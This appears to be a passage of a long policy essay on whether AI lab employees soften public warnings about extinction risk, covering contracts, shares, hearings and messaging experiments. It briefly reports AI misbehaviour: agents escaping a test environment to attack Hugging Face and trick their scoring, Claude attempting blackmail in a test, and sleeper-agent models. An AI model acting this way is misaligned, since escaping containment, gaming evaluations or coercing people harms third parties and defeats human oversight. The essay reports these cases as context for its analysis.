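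The label also affects journalists. Sun said that people in the media mock anyone who seems to believe "doomer hype", and Qureshi said her editors almost always ask whether claims about AI's abilities are just marketing. Employees of AI companies are in a worse position because, Sun thinks, anyone who does policy advocacy on a company's payroll rightly looks like a lobbyist. In the earlier decision rule, this suspicion lowers r, the chance that the audience takes a warning seriously. An employee may stick to explaining her research because she expects the reporter to treat anything more alarming as an advertisement.

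### Contracts and shares

Speaking out could cost some people a lot of money. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although by his own account the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company stopped requiring the promise and released most former employees from it.

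In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, who worked at DeepMind, signed under his own name. California's SB 53 now protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to their managers, but it does not cover opinions shared on a podcast.

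OpenAI's agreements, rather than the "doomer" label, may explain some of the silence before mid-2024. But the agreements prohibited criticism of OpenAI, so a former employee could still have said that AI in general might cause human extinction.

Owning shares can discourage criticism even without such a clause. Sun told 80,000 Hours that many people join AI labs partly because they believe anyone without a stake in AI will end up in a "permanent underclass", a phrase she considers mostly a joke with real anxiety behind it. She had seen many independent writers and policy advocates leave their roles for jobs at the labs. If they now need a communications department's approval to talk to a reporter, the public may hear less from them, whether or not critics call them doomers.

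Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made its employees' shares easier to sell. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10 per cent of them on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, most have to sell through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. An employee who still held shares worth $5 million would lose $50,000 if a careless interview lowered the share price by 1 per cent.

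A general warning about extinction would be unlikely to lower Anthropic's share price. The company had already told investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and they still ordered roughly six times as many shares as were on offer (NDTV Profit, *97 Pages Of Doom*). News of a particular safety failure might well lower the price, so employees who own shares have a stronger reason to keep quiet about their own company than about AI in general.

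The prospectus also gave Anthropic a reason to tolerate blunt employees. According to NDTV Profit, it warned investors that staff who had joined for the safety mission could lose trust in management if they thought the company was falling short. The approaching listing did not stop every employee from giving alarming numbers. By the time the press was covering a draft of the document, Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*.

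Anthropic still adjusted its message for different audiences. *Growth-slowdown dynamics* (Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues) reported that while Amodei was publicly calling for limits on the pace of AI development, the company talked about curing diseases in some of its meetings with investors. A company trying to sell shares has a reason to emphasize benefits whether or not anyone has called it a doomer.

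### How much the label explains

Nearly all the restraint that Nanda described would exist without the word "doomer". He presented getting permission to speak to the media, choosing words carefully and editing podcasts as normal practice at large companies, and said he would expect the same reticence in most industries. Anthropic also offers some evidence that the label is not the main cause of restraint. Officials accused it of fear-mongering more than any other lab, yet one of its employees said that speaking bluntly had few consequences there. However, that employee was describing conversations inside the company, not interviews.

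The label could still have an indirect effect, by making communications departments more cautious. After Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, an alarming quotation from one of its researchers could cause the company political trouble as well as embarrassment. In the rule for interviews, that raises q, the chance that a researcher loses her permission after a blunt remark. She might notice only that approval had become harder to get. But nothing in the 2025 discussion shows that this happened. Nanda brought up politics there mainly to explain why a mass resignation by safety researchers might achieve little "in the current political climate".

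Comparing the same employees' interviews with their personal posts, before and after October 2025, could help explain any change in what they tell the media. If only the interviews became milder, their employers' communications departments would be the likelier cause. If the posts did too, fear of public reaction would be more plausible, though the employees might also have become less worried.

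## What researchers tell lawmakers

Nate Soares, who had wanted lab employees to say openly that the race to superintelligence should stop, thinks many people are timid in private too. That suggests they fear more than bad publicity, since a researcher having dinner with a politician has no communications department editing her words and no reporter hoping for a headline. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urges people worried about AI, especially those who work on policy in Washington, to tell officials what they really believe.

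### Soares's evidence

Soares says he encouraged the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest things they said were roughly that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were "much bigger than that". He feared that AI systems would improve themselves, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and he thought this could start in as little as three years.

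In a discussion under the essay, Soares dated the dinner to late 2024, before Sacks started work at the White House, so Sacks's attacks there cannot explain the guests' caution. Critics were already using "doomer" against people like Christiano, but another reason for the caution seems to be that the guests misjudged what the official was ready to hear. Soares said the official's answer surprised them, and that they were much blunter at later meetings he attended. He suspects this kind of misjudgment is common, because people who feel uncomfortable about saying something unusual easily conclude that it would be badly received.

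He also thinks caution weakened SB 1047, the California AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He advised friends who were helping to draft it to be much more explicit that AI could cause extinction, and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The final bill covered "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, but did not mention extinction. The provisions closest to Soares's concern covered serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight and required developers to be able to shut a model down.

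One of the drafters concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial, and that a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson from what Republicans were saying about AI regulation in general. Senator Ted Cruz complained of "artificial roadblocks" in the race with China, and JD Vance said that rules would entrench established technology companies. Soares took this to mean that politicians had not understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction. He added that people who really expected everyone to die would look odd asking for annual safety reports. He admitted that he and the drafter had both interpreted the same events to fit what they already believed.

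A commenter thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and could not see who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that he had mainly wanted the bill to name the danger. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he said hindsight might have altered his memory. Opponents attacked the bill as a doomer project despite its mild wording.

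Soares's other evidence came from asking people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Some members of Congress praised it privately, but none would do so in public. National security professionals were far more willing. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven, of whom five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, quotes six people with a background in national security, all of whom had left the government post that made their opinion valuable. Like researchers who have just resigned from a lab, they had less to lose than people still in office. But a member of Congress might also praise a book privately out of politeness, or find it interesting without wanting to endorse the claim in its title.

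The endorsements impressed the drafter of SB 1047, who told Soares that they were "slightly breaking" the drafter's idea of what Washington considered acceptable. The drafter still wasn't sure the bill should have been blunter, because a message that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

All of this comes from one advocate, who chose which stories to tell and ended his essay by asking readers to pre-order his book. He said he was not free to share all the details of such dinners, so nobody can ask the official or the other guests for their versions. People had also told him that officials who talk about extinction are probably just telling supporters what they want to hear.

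Others who know the same circle disagreed about how common such timidity is. Soares suggested that people who spend their time arguing over whether the risk is 25 per cent or 90 per cent sound hesitant in front of officials and forget to say that the whole situation is reckless. The commenter who had defended SB 1047's drafters doubted that this was a big effect and knew nobody who spoke timidly to officials for that reason. They said people they knew who had worked on the bill would happily call it "ridiculous" that AI companies faced no constraints to help reduce extreme risks. Soares thought even that was timid, because people use "risks" to describe unlikely events. Another commenter agreed that people sounded uncertain, but thought they were mainly worried that officials would find their real position unpalatable. A third wrote that, to someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent, a campaign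 to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, so that person could not honestly tell an official that it "should stop" without saying much more about how.

### What witnesses have said in Congress

Official records of hearings offer a way to check whether Soares's dinner was typical. Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), begins rather like his story, with the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, warning of dangers that included "potentially even human extinction" before any witness had spoken. But he had just been reading the witnesses' written testimony, which he said reinforced the public's nightmares. He told them this was not a criticism, because they had given "objective, fact-based views". A politician who is the first to mention extinction aloud may therefore be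 repeating what researchers have already written. The official at Soares's dinner may well have got his fear of self-improving AI from researchers too.

In his opening statement, Amodei divided the dangers into short-term, medium-term and long-term. He described the long-term question as "whether models might threaten humanity as they become truly autonomous", then set it aside. He wanted to concentrate his "short remarks" on medium-term risks because of their "alarming combination of imminence and severity", and he then discussed biological weapons.

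Soares objects when speakers who are more worried about superintelligence talk about another danger instead. Amodei, though, named the larger danger first and gave a reason for moving on. His company had also just spent six months studying biological misuse with outside experts, so he had specific findings to report. Fear of the "doomer" label is unlikely to explain his focus on misuse, because he had signed the public statement on extinction two months earlier.

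The senators' questions then took the discussion further. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* was meant to collect a handful of quotations, but its compiler found that the hearing had spent "a surprising amount" of time on existential risk and related subjects. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended both witnesses and senators for a "substantive discussion" of existential risk. A witness's prepared opening, read alone, could therefore make him seem less willing to discuss the risk than he was.

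Two years later, on 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI "must lead". According to the transcript (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025), a lawmaker again raised loss of control first. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

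One witness, Mark Beall, had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now handled government affairs for the AI Policy Network. He told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He said Nobel and Turing laureates were warning that people might lose control of very advanced systems, and asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure that risk. He also said, "We can neither afford to be techno-optimist or doomers."

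Beall gave much the same warning as the people critics call doomers, but distanced himself from the label. He evidently expected the committee to know the word and dislike it. The label seems to have affected how he introduced himself more than what he asked for, although without earlier drafts of his statement nobody can tell what he left out.

Jack Clark appeared beside him for Anthropic. His written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), made "two essential points": that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because "we have to get safety right". He had made the same argument in an interview for Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), saying that America would have "a whole pile of other work" to do.

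Four months after his testimony, Clark described AI systems as mysterious creatures and called himself "deeply afraid". Sacks's October attack came after both texts, so it cannot explain why the testimony was milder. Sacks had accused Anthropic of hype on his podcast that May, which may have made Clark more careful. The testimony may also have been milder because witnesses before a committee on China usually start with China.

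Clark's spoken answers also seem to have been reassuring. Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes an account by Peter Wildeford, who wrote that Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Dunn also raised research on "sleeper agents", AI models that behave normally for months before they do something harmful. Clark tried to reassure him. But Dunn knew about the blackmail because Anthropic had published that frightening result in a technical paper, so the testimony alone doesn't show everything the company had told Congress.

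The same committee returned to AI in April 2026 with a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* lists three witnesses, from the Brookings Institution, the Silverado Policy Accelerator and the America First Policy Institute. None of them represented an AI company, but Mahmood (2026), the witness from the America First Policy Institute, cited a letter from OpenAI to the committee and an Anthropic report on "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one. If extinction hardly came up, that was probably because the committee had asked about something else.

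These hearings are too few and too different to show whether researchers became more cautious over time. A Democrat chaired the 2023 hearing, which was about regulating AI, while Republicans chaired the later ones, which were about China. By then, Anthropic had also grown from a small company into a government contractor. Committees choose their witnesses and may prefer people whose way of speaking suits them. Most conversations with lawmakers take place in offices and leave no transcript.

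The hearings make Soares's story more believable in one respect. In both 2023 and 2025, a lawmaker talked about AI escaping human control before any expert did so aloud. Vance, who had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, later considered the problem too. After he read "AI 2027", an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this meant Vance was determined to race, but Soares was pleased that he was considering the real question.

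### ControlAI in Britain

ControlAI, the nonprofit that paid online creators to make videos about extinction, also takes that message to British politicians. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports the group's claim that more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties support its calls for stronger safeguards on advanced AI. They have given the kind of public support that Soares could not get from members of Congress.

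The two cases differ because a call for safeguards is much easier to support than a book that says everyone will die. British law also limits election spending tightly, and a British politician has little reason to fear anything like Leading the Future. The figure comes from ControlAI and counts only the politicians who said yes. To judge how well blunt briefings work, we would need to know how many politicians the group approached, and ideally compare them with a similar number who heard a milder version. Still, talking openly about extinction did not prevent the group from winning support in Parliament.

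### Choosing a milder message because it works

The main alternative to the idea that researchers fear the "doomer" label is that they moderate what they say for strategic reasons. This fits how the AI safety movement has usually operated. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game", in which advocates took jobs in labs, government and think tanks and argued for caution from there. People in these jobs depend on their colleagues' trust, so they have a reason to sound moderate even if nobody calls them doomers.

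Some advocates now openly recommend moderation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on the public. Existential risk performed worst of all the themes in their second test, which had 1,063 respondents. They advise campaigners to talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, and believe this will help bring about regulation. They don't hide their own concern, and their introduction lists human extinction among the possible risks. A campaigner who followed their advice would leave extinction out of a leaflet to make it more persuasive, rather than out of fear.

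Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a larger test in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Its staff described the results in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. Of 11 arguments, the one about AI's effects on the environment was the most effective at making people willing to act, and the one about superintelligent AI causing human extinction was the least effective. On the lab's index, the environment scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

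The top argument scored exactly 100, so the index probably measures each argument against the best one, and the score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. If each participant read one argument and the groups were equal in size, about 315 people read the one about extinction. With groups that small, a gap of a few percentage points in a measure such as petition signing could be chance, but the difference between first and last place on the index looks too large for that.

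The lab registered its plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. But the lab has roots in the climate movement. Its founder worked with Extinction Rebellion, and the Truthout article urges climate groups to campaign against data centres. The lab also warned in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund funding proposal for the research, that messages that succeed in an experiment may fail to mobilize anyone outside it.

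Its trial measured willingness to act, and people can believe a warning without seeing what they could do about it. A data centre needs planning permission and a water supply, so local residents can object to it at a council meeting. They have no similar way to object to superintelligence. Job losses show the same gap between worry and action. People mention them unprompted more often than any other harm, yet they came well below the environment in the trial. Anger, not fear, was the emotion most closely associated with action, and people can more easily get angry with a company that wants their town's water than with a machine that doesn't exist yet.

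Unlike the trial's participants, a member of Congress can propose a law. The trial gives campaigners a good reason to avoid mentioning extinction in a petition, but it is weak evidence about what a researcher should tell a senator. It also came too late to guide anyone in 2023 or 2024. When Social Change Lab applied for funding, it wrote that "virtually no empirical research" existed on how to mobilize people over AI. Anyone who toned down a warning in those years because a milder one would "work better" was mostly relying on instinct about how others would react, which is hard to separate from nervousness.

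Only weak evidence supports another argument for leaving out extinction, which is that it distracts people from harms that are already happening. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes three experiments by the University of Zurich with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophe made participants more afraid of it, but they still worried more about present problems such as bias and job losses.

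Soares replies that the milder messages fail because of how they sound. He says that someone who thinks bioterrorism is a secondary problem will tend to argue about it in ways that seem slightly "off", and listeners will decide that she is either confused or not being frank. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, her audience will treat the belief as shameful, and she may wrongly conclude that the belief itself put them off. He also advises speakers who think the chance of extinction is large against saying that it is worth attention "even if" the chance is tiny. One commenter noticed from online discussions that many sceptics take the tiny-chance argument to be the whole case for AI safety, and regard it as a trick.

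The British trial counts against this reply. Participants read a text, so a nervous speaker could not have put them off, and the text about extinction stated its subject plainly but still came last. But Soares's experience is mainly with officials and well-connected people, who could act on the problem if they were convinced. He may be right about them even if most of the public would rather sign a petition about water than one about extinction.

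### Telling fear from strategy

One way to separate the two motives is to compare what researchers say in public with what they say in confidence. Suppose a confidential meeting carries no risk of public attack, so p in the earlier decision rule falls to zero. The table uses the same invented values for the mild warning as before. The first researcher thinks officials might well take a blunt warning seriously (r = 0.3), but worries that critics will attack her if she gives one in public (p = 0.4). The second is less worried about attacks (p = 0.2), but thinks a blunt warning has almost no chance of persuading anyone (r = 0.05).

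| | Blunt warning, net | Mild warning, net | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher, in public | −10 | 5 | Mild |
| First researcher, in confidence | 30 | 10 | Blunt |
| Second researcher, in public | −15 | 5 | Mild |
| Second researcher, in confidence | 5 | 10 | Mild |

A researcher who is mild only out of fear and one who expects a mild warning to work better sound the same in public. In confidence, the first speaks bluntly and the second stays mild. The members of Congress who praised Soares's book behaved like the first researcher, if their praise was sincere. The guests at his dinner behaved more like the second. They were cautious even where no critic could hear them, and they became blunter after seeing an official take extinction seriously, which would have raised their estimate of r.

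The table simplifies real meetings. A guest may not care what Sacks thinks of her but still fear seeming like a crank to the official she is meeting, and the official's answer would have eased that fear as well as raised her estimate of r. A strategist may also have good reasons to be blunter in private, if officials are more open-minded there. The table doesn't explain why the second researcher's r is so low, and the label itself may have lowered it.

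An experiment could help show whether researchers who soften their advice to lawmakers do so because they fear exposure or because they think milder advice is more persuasive. Each researcher would write a page of advice to a legislator, with half told it would appear under their names and half told it would stay confidential. Within each group, half would first read evidence that officials respond well to blunt warnings. If confidentiality made the advice blunter, the writers had probably feared exposure. If the evidence made it blunter, they had probably been writing what they thought would persuade. Showing some of them a recent attack on "doomers" beforehand would test whether the label itself changes their advice.

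Old planning documents would be the best available evidence of why an organization made its past statements. An organization that decided in 2023 to lead with the risk of biological weapons, and recorded why it thought legislators would listen, can reasonably claim that it was acting strategically. That claim would be weaker if its first memo recommending a calmer tone dated from the week after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

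## The public warnings of September 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

The letter followed an accident at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity test that month, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and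 about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to trick it. The agents weren't trying to seize power, but people who feared losing control of AI could now cite an attack on a real company.

The year before, Nanda had said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for a shutdown. The letter drew 1,100 signers, but it asked for a way to slow down, which is a much milder request. Signing was also fairly safe, since critics would have struggled to dismiss that many people as cranks when some of them ran the companies.

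### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

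Coxon was leaving the industry, so he no longer needed a company's permission to speak or the goodwill of a future employer. He did give up his Anthropic shares. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, employees had to stay for six months before any shares vested, and he left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI. His complaint was narrower than "gambling with our lives" suggests. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, though he worried that pressure to move fast could make teams cut corners.

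People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but few outside the industry had noticed. According to Lichtenberg, Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first two days.

Another difference, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, was that important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the researcher who had resigned. Within about a day Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning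 superintelligence, which means making sure that such a system would do what people want.

Two other Anthropic safety researchers also supported Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". The Peak's *the ai apocalypse warnings are getting louder* quotes Samuel Marks writing that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". All three men posted on X, which fits Nanda's 2025 guess that companies object less to an alarming post than to an unauthorized interview.

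Employees of rival companies, who unlike Coxon could still lose their jobs, also gave public warnings. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". On 11 September, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all".

### The group chat

Some Anthropic employees reacted to the resignation as if Coxon had said in public what they were already saying to each other. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times, quotes two messages from a company chat. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing.

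Employees wrote these messages to one another, not to reporters or campaigners, so the messages are better evidence of private views than most of what people say about their own candour. They indicate that some staff had been discussing the danger more frankly at work than in public. But "all" was one employee's word, and colleagues who disagreed may have stayed out of the conversation. The messages also don't show why the discussion had been private. An employee might voice a fear only in a company chat because of the media rules Nanda described, or because she has no public audience.

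Coxon wrote in his posts that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, told the New York Times that for a long time people had not spoken too publicly because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme", but that there was now "a bit of a dam break".

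Leahy described almost exactly the effect the "doomer" label would have if it worked. However, he runs campaigns to make people speak more bluntly, and both he and Coxon were explaining other people's motives. Neither mentioned Sacks or any other politician, and a researcher can worry about seeming too extreme to her colleagues or to a journalist without thinking about the White House.

A survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 suggests that many people in the field were worried well before Coxon resigned. Respondents gave a median chance of 10 per cent, and a mean of 18 per cent, that AI would cause extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered, according to SMARTmania. The results did not appear until September 2026. Only 1,489 people replied, about a tenth of those contacted, and those most interested in the danger may have been more likely to reply. Hubinger's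 estimate was still considerably more alarming than the median, because it covered only extinction within ten years.

### The frominside.ai films

After Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research released filmed interviews on frominside.ai with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss. Kokotajlo said that a superintelligence would be roughly as powerful as a god and that probably nobody would control it.

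Nanda, still at DeepMind, gave a chance of at least 10 per cent and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In 2025 he had explained how researchers choose technical language to avoid hostile headlines, but a figure like that easily becomes a headline. He may have become more worried since then. He may also have thought that giving a number would cause him little trouble when so many others were doing the same. Asked why he stayed, he said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger.

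According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, his colleague Mary Phuong raised the question of motives herself, telling viewers they should certainly be suspicious of what she said because the lab paid her.

Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. The films show that some current employees were willing to talk about extinction on camera, but not how many of their colleagues agree. The only participant from Anthropic was Ladish, a former employee.

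### The executives

On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman and Musk quickly agreed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

In October 2025 Amodei answered Sacks with a statement that hardly mentioned danger from AI itself. Eleven months later he asked his whole industry to slow down, which went much further than the transparency rules he had defended against Sacks. He still did not use the religious language he had criticized in January. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that he also warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year.

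The executives still attached conditions for slowing down. Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two people who attended. Companies worried that agreeing to slow down together might break antitrust law, and that Chinese competitors would catch up. Irving, who thought these objections were too convenient, told Reuters that the companies exaggerated the extent to which this was purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally.

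Anthropic's lobbying also seems to have been gentler than its chief executive's essay. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticized the company for quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would make dangerous AI development hard to stop. As he described it, the commerce secretary would have to persuade a court in Washington that there was an imminent risk and that nothing less restrictive would work, and any order to halt training would expire after 45 days. He thought it unclear whether even a credible 10 per cent chance of extinction the following year would be enough. Coxon had accused executives of being calmer in public than in private, but here Anthropic's public argument was more alarming than its private request. Commercial interest could explain that difference without any fear of being called a doomer.

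### The renewed attacks

Critics responded in familiar terms. Trump spoke of "negative forces", and Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, suggested that someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation. The rapid support from Coxon's colleagues might look coordinated, and the New York Times found that employees at several companies had organized in encrypted chats and at private dinners. But people can organize after a resignation without having staged it, and even a staged resignation would not make Hubinger's estimate insincere.

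Others thought Anthropic was advertising. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people widely treated Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing" before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. Admitting that a company has no plan for controlling its future products would be an odd way to advertise it to investors. Investors later rushed to buy the shares, so the admission evidently did little damage, but nobody has shown that Hubinger made it to sell shares.

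The most organized attack was on Amodei. On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo circulating in the White House that week. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, argued that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the builders of the movement's network. He accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living.

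Almost none of this was about whether AI is dangerous. Like Sacks in 2025, the adviser made a belief about AI sound like a sign of belonging to the wrong political tribe. He also brought up animal welfare and civil rights for "digital minds", which might repel conservative readers who had no opinion about superintelligence. Curi and Caputo note that he did not directly tie these causes to Amodei. They also found critics of effective altruism outside Trump's circle, including a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who called the movement's claims about AI safety "bullshit".

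Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development, yet Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of "doomerism". Sources told Curi and Caputo that his politics and his focus on safety made him an easy target. The backlash a warning drew evidently depended partly on who gave it, so an employee at a company on better terms with the White House could say much the same thing and expect less trouble.

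Dario Amodei and his colleagues had been trying to separate themselves from effective altruism before the memo. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother has insisted in interviews that he is not a member. These denials concern the movement's name rather than the risk from AI, so he could still ask the industry to slow down, as he did in September 2026.

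### Critics with better arguments

Some critics accepted that researchers were sincere but thought they were wrong. Sara Hooker, who used to work with Google and co-founded the AI company Adaption, gave her view in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*. She worried about misinformation and agents with access to people's bank accounts, but did not consider extinction a credible risk. She recalled that Altman had thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that now seems quaint, was too dangerous to release. She also asked why executives who controlled the technology did not act on their fears, and who would decide which companies had to slow down.

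The history of GPT-2 is a good reason to distrust executives' judgment of danger, but a false alarm about a weak model is weak evidence about a much stronger one. Hooker's question about who decides is harder to answer. If the largest companies set the pace, a slowdown could protect their lead, whatever they believe about extinction.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher, said that the arguments for extinction "don't really hold water" and called them "sci-fi". He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Coxon conceded that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Specific scenarios can sometimes be checked. For example, researchers at the RAND Corporation concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear weapons to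 be used, because the systems that control them have safeguards, though they thought this could change if AI became part of the decision chain.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects to the numbers. Her book *Prophecy*, quoted by The Irish Times, cites nine experts who gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another study it cites, 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, and other experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Hubinger's figure is at least 26 times higher for a much shorter period. Véliz suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but says predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The superforecasters made their estimates well before the attack on Hugging Face. If we are clueless, that is a reason to distrust their low figure as well as Hubinger's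 high one.

Critics on the left revived the argument that warnings of extinction distract from AI's existing harms. Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. Companies have helped to spread the story, but so have academics and nonprofits with nothing to sell.

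### The employees who laughed

Some people in the industry found the warnings funny. The BBC spoke to several extinction sceptics who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some replied with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, which retells the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there, not named by Mesazhi, thought the fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence.

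Anonymous mockery could mean that people who doubt the danger also face social pressure. Guerrero-Saade claimed that talk of extinction helps frontier labs to recruit "certain types of folks". If he is right, someone on a safety team who thinks the danger is negligible may be surrounded by colleagues who disagree. Research on the spiral of silence suggests that this would make her less willing to say so. After 8 September she might also have feared seeming callous, or seeming loyal to her employer because she owned shares in it.

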